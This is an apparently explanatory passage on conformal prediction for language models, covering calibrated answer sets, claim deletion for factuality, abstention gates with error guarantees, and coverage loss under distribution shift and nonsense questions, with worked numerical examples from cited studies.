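A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, used this to build a set of answers one at a time, with a calibrated rule for when to stop. Their procedure has three thresholds:

1. The model generates a new answer.
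2. The procedure discards the answer if the model gave it a probability below λ₂, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set (a similarity above λ₁). Otherwise the answer joins the set.
3. The procedure computes a confidence score for the whole set. It stops if the score is at least λ₃ or if the model has reached its maximum number of samples, and otherwise returns to step 1.

The simplest version takes a fixed number of samples. If each sample independently had a 0.3 chance of being acceptable, the probability that seven samples were all bad would be 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so seven would be enough for a 90% target of getting at least one acceptable answer. But the chance is unknown and varies from question to question, so the developer has to use calibration questions to find good thresholds.

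With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the procedure finds an acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new questions. The δ allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative.

Quach and colleagues tested this on answering TriviaQA questions with the model LLaMA-13B, summarizing news articles, and writing chest X-ray reports, with at most 20 samples per input. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average share of sets without an acceptable answer often matched the target and never exceeded it. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

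Some target failure rates cannot be met. If 20 samples contain no acceptable answer for 15% of questions, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate down to 10%, and the procedure returns no thresholds. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that the method is useful only if the questions can be answered and the model produces good answers often enough.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, proposed working out the lowest achievable failure rate before choosing a target. The developer samples answers to n calibration questions and counts the number m for which every sample is wrong. Li and colleagues put the floor at m/(n + 1). (Their calibration formula actually needs a target of at least (m + 1)/(n + 1), but the difference is negligible with the 2,000 calibration questions they used.)

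They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of general, scientific, medical and financial questions, again with 20 samples each. Coverage usually fell short when the target was below the floor, and it met or nearly met the target when the target was above the floor. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less.

The floor can be very high. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) drew 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. With Qwen3-8B, coverage was 81% on TriviaQA, 53% on PopQA and 37% on SimpleQA, all collections of short factual questions. Each figure equals the share of questions for which at least one of the 50 answers matched the reference answer, so the sets could not have done better. Across all six collections in the study, this share rose only from 61% with Qwen3-8B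 to 66% with Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters.

A gate could use this failure as a signal to abstain. Azizi trained a detector that adds an "abstain" label to the set when the right answer seems to be missing from the samples. On average across 29 combinations of model and dataset, the detector added the label to 46% of sets. The right answer was missing in 57% of those cases, but the model had produced it in the other 43%, so a gate that abstained at every label would have withheld many answers unnecessarily.

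The stopping rule may not detect that a question has no right answer. One rule that Quach and colleagues tested stops sampling as soon as the set contains one sufficiently probable answer. If a model is over-confident about an invented treaty, sampling can end after its first answer, and the user sees a set with a single answer, which looks like certainty.

### Deleting claims until the rest is right

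A long answer is often partly right. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) make such an answer less specific until what remains is probably true. Suppose a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was born in Lexington, Kentucky. The town is wrong, because he was born near Hodgenville, but "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is right.

Mohri and Hashimoto connect vague answers to prediction sets by associating each answer with the set of all statements that imply it. "Born in Kentucky" has a larger set than "born in Lexington, Kentucky" because every birthplace in the state implies it. An answer is correct exactly when its set contains the true statement, so making an answer vaguer has the same effect as enlarging a prediction set. The program never has to list the set, and the user receives ordinary text.

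The method deletes whole claims. GPT-4 writes an answer, a prompt splits it into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. For every calibration question, a person or program checks which claims the reference material supports. The answer's nonconformity score is the highest confidence score among its false claims. If an answer has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and only the third is false, the score is 0.80, because deleting every claim at or below 0.80 leaves two claims, both true.

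The developer then sets the threshold as in split conformal prediction, for example with α = 0.1, and the method deletes every claim in a new answer whose confidence is at or below the threshold. By the ranking argument, this deletes the most confident false claim, and therefore every false claim, at least 90% of the time, so at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claims. If the method deletes every claim, the empty answer counts as correct and amounts to abstaining.

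With GPT-4, the share of answers free of errors rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of long factual answers. It rose from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The shortened answers kept most of the original claims. But the threshold depends only on the false claim with the highest confidence, so the method relies on false claims having low confidence. If a false premise makes the model highly confident in an invented detail, the method will not delete that detail.

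Deleting claims also works badly when they depend on one another. Removing the third step of a proof leaves the fourth without support, even if the fourth is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, a 2025 follow-up to Mohri and Hashimoto's work, therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples new answers whose claims all have high confidence, instead of deleting claims from an existing answer. It reports that these answers met the factuality target and were more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depended on one another. The calibration becomes unstable or even undefined if the model gives little or no probability to any high-confidence answer. That would be a natural point for an answer gate to abstain.

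A single deletion threshold can also be too strict for some topics and too lenient for others. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, had three open models write 300 long answers on each of eight topics, and used GPT-4o to label the claims as true or false. They then calibrated one threshold on Mistral 7B's answers about inventions and landmarks together. The combined answers met the target rate for being free of false claims, but answers about inventions exceeded it and answers about landmarks fell short.

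Their remedy is to adjust the threshold to each prompt. A small neural network, trained on part of the calibration data, predicts how strict the threshold should be for that prompt. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then uses the rest of the data to calibrate a single threshold for the rescaled scores. The average guarantee holds even if the network's predictions are poor, and in the experiment the method brought both topics close to the target. The improvement for individual topics is not guaranteed, and it depends on the calibration data containing similar prompts.

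The bigger limitation is that the scores separate true claims from false ones poorly. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six claim scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a score that finds every false claim without flagging any true ones. On Mistral 7B's answers, the best of the six reached 0.36, and a random score reached 0.19. With scores this weak, a strict target forces the method to delete many true claims along with the false ones.

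### Abstaining below a calibrated threshold

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that directly calibrates the decision to answer or abstain. It samples several responses to a question and asks the model how similar they are. It answers if their agreement meets a threshold set on calibration questions, and otherwise abstains. In the paper's experiments, the method kept the rate of wrong answers within its limit. On long responses it abstained much less than methods based on the model's probabilities, and on the short answers of TriviaQA it did about equally well.

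They set the threshold with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of the chance of missing the right answer. In an answer gate, the loss for a question is 1 if the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a right answer or abstains. Let L̂(t) be the average loss over n calibration questions when the threshold is t. The developer picks the lowest t for which

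(n / (n + 1)) · L̂(t) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the new question also gets a wrong answer. With 999 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the developer can lower the threshold as long as the gate releases at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05.

The proof again treats the new question as one of n + 1 exchangeable questions. It works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter, and a gate's loss has this property because raising t can only turn released answers into abstentions. (Li and colleagues use the same formula for their sets, with a loss of 1 when a set contains no acceptable answer.)

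### Two different error limits

Conformal risk control limits the probability that the gate answers a question and gets it wrong. People can easily mistake this for a limit on the error among answers, but the two are related by

P(answered and wrong) = answer rate × error among answers

If the gate answers every question, limiting wrong answers to 5% of all questions also limits the error rate among its answers to 5%. If it answers only a quarter of the questions, that error rate can be as high as 20%, and if it answers one in twenty, every answer can be wrong. A gate that never answers also meets the limit.

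A company that pays for each wrong answer needs to know the error rate over all questions, including those on which the model abstains. A user who has just received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is the error rate among answered questions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the earlier method for not limiting this second rate, since anyone can see whether the model has answered.

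Neither limit prevents a gate from answering nonsense questions. If 3% of the questions are nonsense with no answer, and the gate answers all the others correctly, it can answer every nonsense question and still meet a 5% limit of either kind.

The formula above cannot limit the error rate among released answers because that rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. If a gate releases ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes five of the right ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

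### Testing thresholds with exact limits

Learn then Test, a calibration framework from 2021, can handle such quantities by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. Quach and colleagues used it to choose their three thresholds, and the same idea works for a threshold that decides whether to answer or abstain.

Suppose that at threshold t the gate accepts m calibration answers and w of them are wrong. The developer assumes that the true error among answers is α, the highest acceptable value, and calculates the chance of seeing so few errors:

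p = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ w)

If p is at most δ, for example 0.05, the developer concludes that the true error is below α. Equivalently, the developer can calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, which is the highest true error still compatible with the data, and check that it is at most α.

For example, suppose the gate accepts 59 calibration answers and all are right. If the true error were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. Because this is below 0.05, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error is less than 5%. The exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%. With 58 answers, the limit would be 5.03%, which is too high. If one accepted answer is wrong, passing the same test takes at least 93 accepted answers.

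The numbers are for accepted answers, so a gate that answers a quarter of all questions needs about 236 calibration questions to get 59 accepted answers. The binomial formula also requires questions drawn independently from one source, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

Testing many thresholds and choosing the best one makes it more likely that a threshold passes by luck. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.05 and 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which takes 117 accepted answers without an error instead of 59. Fixed-sequence testing instead sets the order of the tests in advance, uses the full δ for each, and stops at the first failure. Quach and colleagues used one part of their calibration data to choose a promising order and a separate part for the tests.

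### How much a strict limit costs

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested a gate of this kind called CIC ("confidence-interval-based calibration"). For each threshold, CIC calculates an upper limit on the error among answers. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the target, it selects the one with the highest answer rate. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

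They tried CIC with seven open models on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of ten sampled answers differ. They used half the data for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows average results for four of the models with the Clopper-Pearson limit.

| Questions | Model | Error with no gate | Error among answers, 5% target | Answer rate, 5% target | Error among answers, 10% target | Answer rate, 10% target |
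|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62.1% | 8.8% | 99.9% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 9.0% | 93.7% |
| TriviaQA | Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 3.7% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 23.8% | 8.6% | 51.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
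| CommonsenseQA | Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 4.0% | 17.6% | 9.0% | 62.3% |

The error among answers was below the target in every row but one, usually by less than 1.5 percentage points. Stricter targets lowered the answer rate by very different amounts. On CommonsenseQA, lowering the target from 10% to 5% reduced the answer rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 87% to 66%, but that of Qwen2.5-3B from 62% to 18%. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences. Without a gate, Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA were wrong about equally often, at 16.8% and 16.3%, yet with a 5% target they answered 66% and 24% of the questions. Semantic entropy must have separated right answers from wrong ones much better in the first case.

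The exception is Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, where the average error was 5.5% against a target of 5%. CIC found no acceptable threshold in 86 of the 100 splits, so the average covers only the other 14, in which the calibration data probably happened to look unusually good. The guarantee limits how often calibration produces a bad threshold across all splits, including those that produce no threshold. A threshold therefore deserves less trust if a developer obtained it by repeating a calibration that usually fails.

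The choice of limit also affects whether a threshold can be found. Dong and Shinnou tried a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the observed error rate. With no errors and δ = 0.05, this formula requires 600 accepted answers to certify a 5% error rate, about ten times as many as the exact limit. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, it yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

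Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds, but their experiments used the full δ for each one. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure. Their algorithm instead checks every score in the calibration set as a possible threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes. The test results suggest that this did little harm here, but a developer who needs the stated guarantee should divide δ as the theorem does.

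### Fixing the answer rate instead

Xu and colleagues instead have the developer choose the answer rate, and their method then estimates how many of the answers will be right. They set the threshold by applying the ranking argument to the uncertainty scores, without looking at whether the answers are right. With this threshold, the gate answers a share of new questions between 1 − α, the chosen answer rate, and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

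Bayes' rule then gives a lower bound on the accuracy of those answers:

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

In this formula, c is the number of calibration questions the model gets right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those answers the gate accepts. Suppose the model gets 60% of a large calibration set right and the developer wants it to answer half of all questions. If the gate accepts three quarters of the right answers, the bound is about 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 90%.

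Xu and colleagues treat c/n, the model's accuracy on the calibration set, as its true accuracy, although it is only an estimate from a sample. The bound on the answer rate is sound, but the bound on accuracy is therefore closer to an estimate than a guarantee. Unlike the exact binomial limit, it includes no margin for an unlucky calibration set.

Most of their paper is about finding a better score. They reason that an answer is more likely to be right if the layers that store a model's factual knowledge played a large part in producing it. For each token, they measure how much these layers contribute to the network's activations, how far the layers change the direction of those activations, and whether the resulting activations resemble those behind earlier right or wrong answers. A trained classifier combines these measurements with the token's probability.

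They tested the score with three models from Google and Meta, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on six datasets covering factual questions, common misconceptions, science, commonsense and school mathematics. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based only on the tokens' probabilities. The improvement was largest on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions, where the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.86. On CommonsenseQA it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72.

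Xu and colleagues set no target for the error rate among answers. They varied the answer rate from 10% to 90% and reported an average accuracy among answers of 75%, the highest of the methods they compared. They used 80% of each dataset to build the score and tested it on questions from the same dataset, so the results don't show how well the score would work on unfamiliar questions. Earlier experiments with probes suggest that it would do worse.

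### What counts as a right answer

All these guarantees depend on a rule for deciding which answers are right, and the rules differ considerably. Quach and colleagues required trivia answers to match a reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation. They accepted a news summary if it shared enough word sequences with one written by a person. For X-ray reports, a program checked the generated report and the radiologist's report for 14 medical conditions, and the two had to agree on all 14.

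In one example, the model's report placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left. The program's 14 labels do not distinguish left from right, so it accepted the report, which therefore counts as acceptable under the guarantee.

A rule that is too strict about which answers count as correct does less damage than one that is too lenient. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds for the true standard if the rule rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one. The gate or the set is then more cautious than it needs to be. A lenient rule invalidates the guarantee. If a tenth of the answers it accepts are wrong, a gate with a measured error of 5% has a true error of about 14.5%.

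The TriviaQA results for CIC may have this problem. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher, and the small model Qwen2.5-3B got 84% of the questions right. Azizi used a different matching rule and found that the larger Qwen3-8B gave at least one right answer in 50 attempts for only 81% of TriviaQA questions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of questions, but it suggests that the 0.6 threshold is too low. If so, the true error rate among answers was higher than the table shows. The CommonsenseQA results don't have this problem, because the program only has to compare the chosen option with the right one.

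Other researchers have tried to make the check more reliable. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer and its reference as full statements, and accepted the answer if a second program scored their agreement above 0.8. Otherwise, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both had to judge the answer correct. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used conformal prediction a second time, to calibrate how similar two responses must be to count as the same. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee works with any definition of support, whether the judge is an expert or a program, but its reliability depends on the judge's accuracy.

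## Does the guarantee survive questions unlike those used for calibration?

The method in the earlier multiple-choice example keeps every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. Suppose a user asks which country hosted the signing of an invented treaty, and the model gives one option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The prediction set then contains only one country, which is the most confident output the method can produce. A gate that releases single-answer sets would release it.

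The method compares each option's score with a threshold that the developer fixed in advance. It doesn't check whether the new question resembles the calibration questions. An empty set would be a warning, but the set can't be empty here because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25.

Conformal methods can also give a single answer a number called credibility. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues) defines it as the share of scores that are at least as high as the answer's, counting the answer's score along with the calibration scores. The treaty answer has a score of 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. If 15 of the 19 calibration scores are at least that high, its credibility is (15 + 1)/20, or 80%. Credibility doesn't reveal the nonsense either, because it is calculated from the same over-confident probability.

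Coverage is also meaningless for a nonsense question, because there is no right answer for the set to contain. A developer could fix this by adding the option "none of the above" and counting it as the right answer to nonsense questions. But if the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a country, "none of the above" gets at most 0.03, and the method leaves it out of the set.

### How nonsense dilutes coverage

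Suppose coverage is 90% on ordinary questions and a tenth of the traffic is nonsense. Overall coverage is then

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 0% = 81%

To get back to 90% coverage overall, the sets for ordinary questions would have to contain the right answer every time, which in practice means keeping every option. The sets for nonsense questions would still contain only wrong answers.

A smaller share of nonsense is harder to notice. If it makes up 1% of the traffic, overall coverage is 89.1%. A developer who checked coverage on 1,000 questions could attribute the 0.9-point shortfall from 90% to chance, since the standard error of such a check is about as large.

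### From one exam subject to another

Coverage can also fall on questions that do have right answers. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using LLaMA-13B, a model now several generations old. They took 16 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, and set a separate threshold for each subject, aiming for 90% coverage.

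Kumar and colleagues found that coverage was close to 90% when the calibration and test questions came from the same subject, but only about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. Thresholds carried over better between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

The 83% is one example out of 240 possible pairs, and some subjects had only about 100 questions, so the exact figure means little. The sets were also large even when calibrated on their own subject, averaging 3.2 of the four options in computer science and 3.4 in business ethics.

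### The same questions with different settings

Coverage can fall even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how they ran the model. They varied quantization, which stores the network's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax.

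Lowering the temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 and the other options 0.65, 0.05 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 0.13 and the leading option's rises to 0.86. A threshold of 0.18 calibrated at a temperature of 1 would therefore exclude the right answer from the prediction set at 0.5.

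Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran the models with coarse quantization and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated with each of 12 combinations of settings. Mean coverage was 90.2% when the calibration settings matched those the models ran with, but 63.9% when they didn't, with a worst case of 50.8%. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage.

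The developer can fix this problem by calibrating separately for each combination of settings and using the most lenient of the resulting thresholds. This preserves the guarantee for every combination but makes the sets larger. The fix works because the developer can list the settings in advance, which nobody can do for nonsense questions.

### A limit on the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage can fall when the questions are not exchangeable. Their method gives each calibration question i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and always gives the new question a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives that question's share:

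w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

The threshold q is the smallest calibration score for which the questions scoring q or less have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If even all the calibration questions together fall short of 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the method keeps every answer. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The limit is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

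Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if calibration question i and the new question trade places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the questions are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0, so the usual guarantee holds.

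If the questions are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the two sources. A distance of 0.02 can therefore reduce coverage by at most four percentage points. At a distance of 1, the lower bound on coverage is below zero, so there is no guarantee. Barber and colleagues note that no other method could guarantee coverage in that case without further assumptions.

Weighting the calibration data helps when the developer has some idea which of them resemble the new case. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states, where conditions drifted over two and a half years. With a 90% target, the unweighted method's intervals contained 85.2% of the true values. Reducing the weights by 1% for each step back in time raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider.

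A developer could give more weight to recent calibration questions if users' interests change over time. For a question unlike any used in calibration, the cautious choice is to set all the weights to zero. The limit on lost coverage is then zero, but the prediction set contains every possible answer.

### Weighting by likelihood ratio

If the developer has a sample of the new questions, they can estimate the weights from data. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) studied covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer while the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a quiz service might get more chemistry questions than before, with no change in the right answer to each question.

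The weight of a question x is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common it is in the new source than in the calibration source:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_cal(x)

The method turns these weights into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

p_new = w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

It then finds the threshold from the shares as before, except that the new question has its own weight, w(x), instead of a fixed weight of 1.

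For example, suppose 80 of 100 calibration questions are about history and 20 about chemistry, and the new source has these proportions reversed. Each history question gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each chemistry question a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, for a total of 100. A new chemistry question adds its own weight of 4, so the 20 chemistry calibration questions have 80/104, or 77%, of the total weight and largely determine the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the threshold becomes more lenient if the new source has more of the difficult inputs.

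Relying mainly on 20 questions makes the threshold less stable. The effective number of calibration questions is about 31 in this example, using the common rule of thumb (Σw)² / Σw². *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls the weighted method the standard tool for covariate shift, and gives more exact limits on how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another.

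In practice the developer has to estimate the likelihood ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. If the classifier gives a question a probability p̂ of being new, that question's weight is p̂ / (1 − p̂), up to a constant that cancels out.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. After they artificially shifted the inputs, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the true values against a target of 90%. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

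### When the set contains every answer

The weighted method keeps every answer option when a question is unfamiliar enough. Suppose the new source also has a few questions about law, a subject 50 times as common there as in the calibration source. A new law question has a weight of 50, while the calibration questions still weigh about 100 in total. The law question therefore has a third of the total weight (50/150), and the calibration questions have the other 67%. No threshold can reach the required 90%, so the method keeps every option.

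With α = 0.1, this happens whenever the new question's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration questions' total weight. For 999 calibration questions with an average weight of 1, the limit is 111. A question far from all the calibration data can easily exceed it, because its weight is divided by P_cal(x), which is close to zero.

This result is sensible because, if the calibration source hardly ever produces such questions, the calibration scores carry almost no information about them. Only the set of all answers is then sure to contain the right one.

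An answer gate can treat such a set as a reason to abstain. The infinite threshold keeps all four options, even though the model gave 0.97 to one country. The coverage guarantee is still meaningless for an invented treaty, but abstaining is the right response. However, the gate would also abstain on an easy question about law, because the weight depends on how unfamiliar the question is, not on whether the model can answer it.

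The theorem does not cover questions that could never occur in the calibration source, for which the ratio is infinite. Estimated ratios can also be infinite. One of Tibshirani and colleagues' classifiers sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new. To prevent numerical trouble, they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 0.99/0.01 = 99. With 999 calibration questions of average weight 1, this cap would keep the weight of every new question below the limit of 111, so the method could never abstain by returning the full set.

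### One threshold for a whole batch

Estimating likelihood ratios for text is hard because questions can differ in so many ways. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, warn that errors in the estimated ratio carry over into coverage when the inputs have many dimensions. They therefore fit a threshold that varies with the input, which avoids estimating the whole ratio. Their method still needs unlabelled examples from the new source, and it requires the relation between input and answer to stay the same.

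*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts weighting to language models. The method first converts each question into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together. A classifier then learns to distinguish the embeddings of calibration questions from those of new ones, and its output provides the weights.

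Even with embeddings, a new question can get so large a weight that its set contains every option. Lin and colleagues consider such sets valid but uninformative. They replace the new question's weight w(x) with a number λ that depends only on the calibration questions, by default the largest calibration weight. Every question in the batch then gets the same threshold.

In the quiz example, λ would be 4, the weight of a chemistry question. The law question's share would fall from 33% to 4/104, or about 4%, and its threshold would be finite again. A formula in the paper implies that, with α = 0.1, the threshold is finite for every new question if the effective number of calibration questions is at least 81. If the effective number is below nine, every question in the batch gets a full set.

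The question about the invented treaty therefore gets a single-answer set again. Even if the shift leads the method to lower its probability threshold from 0.18 to 0.05, the three other countries, at 0.01 each, are still excluded. Lin and colleagues get smaller sets for answerable questions but lose the signal that could have made the gate abstain on this one.

They tested the method on the MMLU questions and model outputs from Ye and colleagues' benchmark. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, repeating this for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. The target coverage was 90%.

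With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Lin and colleagues' method raised the median coverage of every model and left far fewer pairs below the target. It helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate. Its prediction sets were generally larger, but only modestly.

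These results suggest that a developer can repair much of the damage from a change of subject. However, Lin and colleagues tested their method mainly against ordinary conformal prediction, so the experiments don't show how it compares with the original weighted version. These experiments, like the original benchmark, provide little evidence about unanswerable questions.

### What reweighting needs

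All these methods for estimating weights need a batch of unlabelled questions from the new source. This is realistic for a company that can collect some questions from a new kind of customer before moving its system to them, but less so for a gate that has to screen a single odd question as it arrives. If only one question in a batch of 10,000 is nonsense, the classifier has a single example from which to learn that nonsense is more common than before.

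The relation between question and answer must also stay the same. If questions are distinguished by their exact wording, one about an invented treaty doesn't violate this condition, because it has no answer whichever source it comes from. But a classifier can only estimate weights by treating similar questions alike, and a question about a real treaty may have nearly the same embedding as one about an invented treaty, although only the first has an answer. Lin and colleagues' theorem guarantees a small loss of coverage only if nearby embeddings have similar score distributions, which may not be true of these two questions.

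The original weighted method is therefore most useful against nonsense that looks unusual, such as random text. It may give a fluent question with a false premise about the same weight and threshold as an ordinary question.

### Nonsense in the calibration set

The calibration set can include nonsense questions, with every direct answer to them counted as wrong. If it has the same mixture of ordinary and nonsense questions as the traffic, the questions are exchangeable again and the guarantees hold for the mixture. However, as with the earlier limits on wrong answers, a gate can meet such a guarantee and still answer many of the nonsense questions.

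A stricter approach sets the threshold using only the nonsense questions. Suppose a developer collects 99 of them, sorts the model's confidence in its answers from lowest to highest, and has the gate answer only when confidence is above the 95th value. A new nonsense question from the same source then gets an answer at most 5% of the time, by the ranking argument. The threshold is higher when the model is more confident about nonsense, so the gate can also withhold right answers. If the 95th value is 0.99, it withholds every right answer with a confidence of 0.99 or less.

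Both approaches rely on future nonsense resembling the nonsense in the calibration set. Suppose the developer calibrates on random text and category mistakes, and the model's confidence on nearly all of them is below 0.40. The threshold will then be about 0.40, and a question with a false premise that the model answers with a confidence of 0.97 will pass. This is a realistic danger because Mason and Anand found that stated confidence was highest on plausible inventions.

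A broader collection would help with the kinds of nonsense it includes, and a developer can add new kinds as they appear in users' questions. But the guarantee doesn't cover kinds still missing from it, for the reason Barber and colleagues give about data unlike anything in the calibration set. A developer could instead screen out unfamiliar inputs before they reach the gate, which takes only examples of ordinary questions.

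## Can a conformal test recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A conformal method can recognise an unfamiliar input if its score measures how well the input fits earlier examples. The scores in the multiple-choice examples only compare the candidate answers with one another, so a question about an invented treaty could still get a single confident answer.

*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) classifies images using an estimate of p(x | y) instead of p(y | x). This estimate measures how common images like x are among examples of the label y.

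They estimate it separately for each label, using only images with that label. They then set a threshold t_y that a share 1 − α of held-out images with the label reach or exceed. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose threshold the image reaches:

C(x) = {y : p(x | y) ≥ t_y}

In the earlier example, a cat-and-dog classifier gave an ordinary picture and a bizarre one the same 0.99 probability of being a cat. Suppose both thresholds are now 0.0001. The ordinary picture has probability 0.001 among cats and 0.00001 among dogs, so its set contains only "cat". The bizarre picture has probability 10⁻¹² among cats and 10⁻¹⁴ among dogs, both below the thresholds, so its set is empty.

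Hechtlinger and colleagues treat an empty set as "I don't know". Scores based on p(y | x) can also produce empty sets for ambiguous inputs. For example, a picture that could equally well be a cat or a dog gets a probability of 0.5 for each label. If the threshold is 0.6, its set is empty when it should contain both labels. With scores based on p(x | y), a picture that resembles both animals gets both labels, and one that resembles neither gets an empty set.

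The coverage guarantee also limits how often ordinary images get an empty set. An empty set never contains the right label, and the sets leave out the right label for at most a fraction α of ordinary images, so at most that fraction can have empty sets.

### Noise, paintings and a boxing match

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million images with 1,000 labels. They used a trained network to turn each image into 2,048 numbers and estimated the densities from those. Densities are hard to estimate accurately with so many numbers, but the method only needs to rank the images in roughly the right order. For comparison, they gave the unfamiliar images to Inception-v4, a standard classifier.

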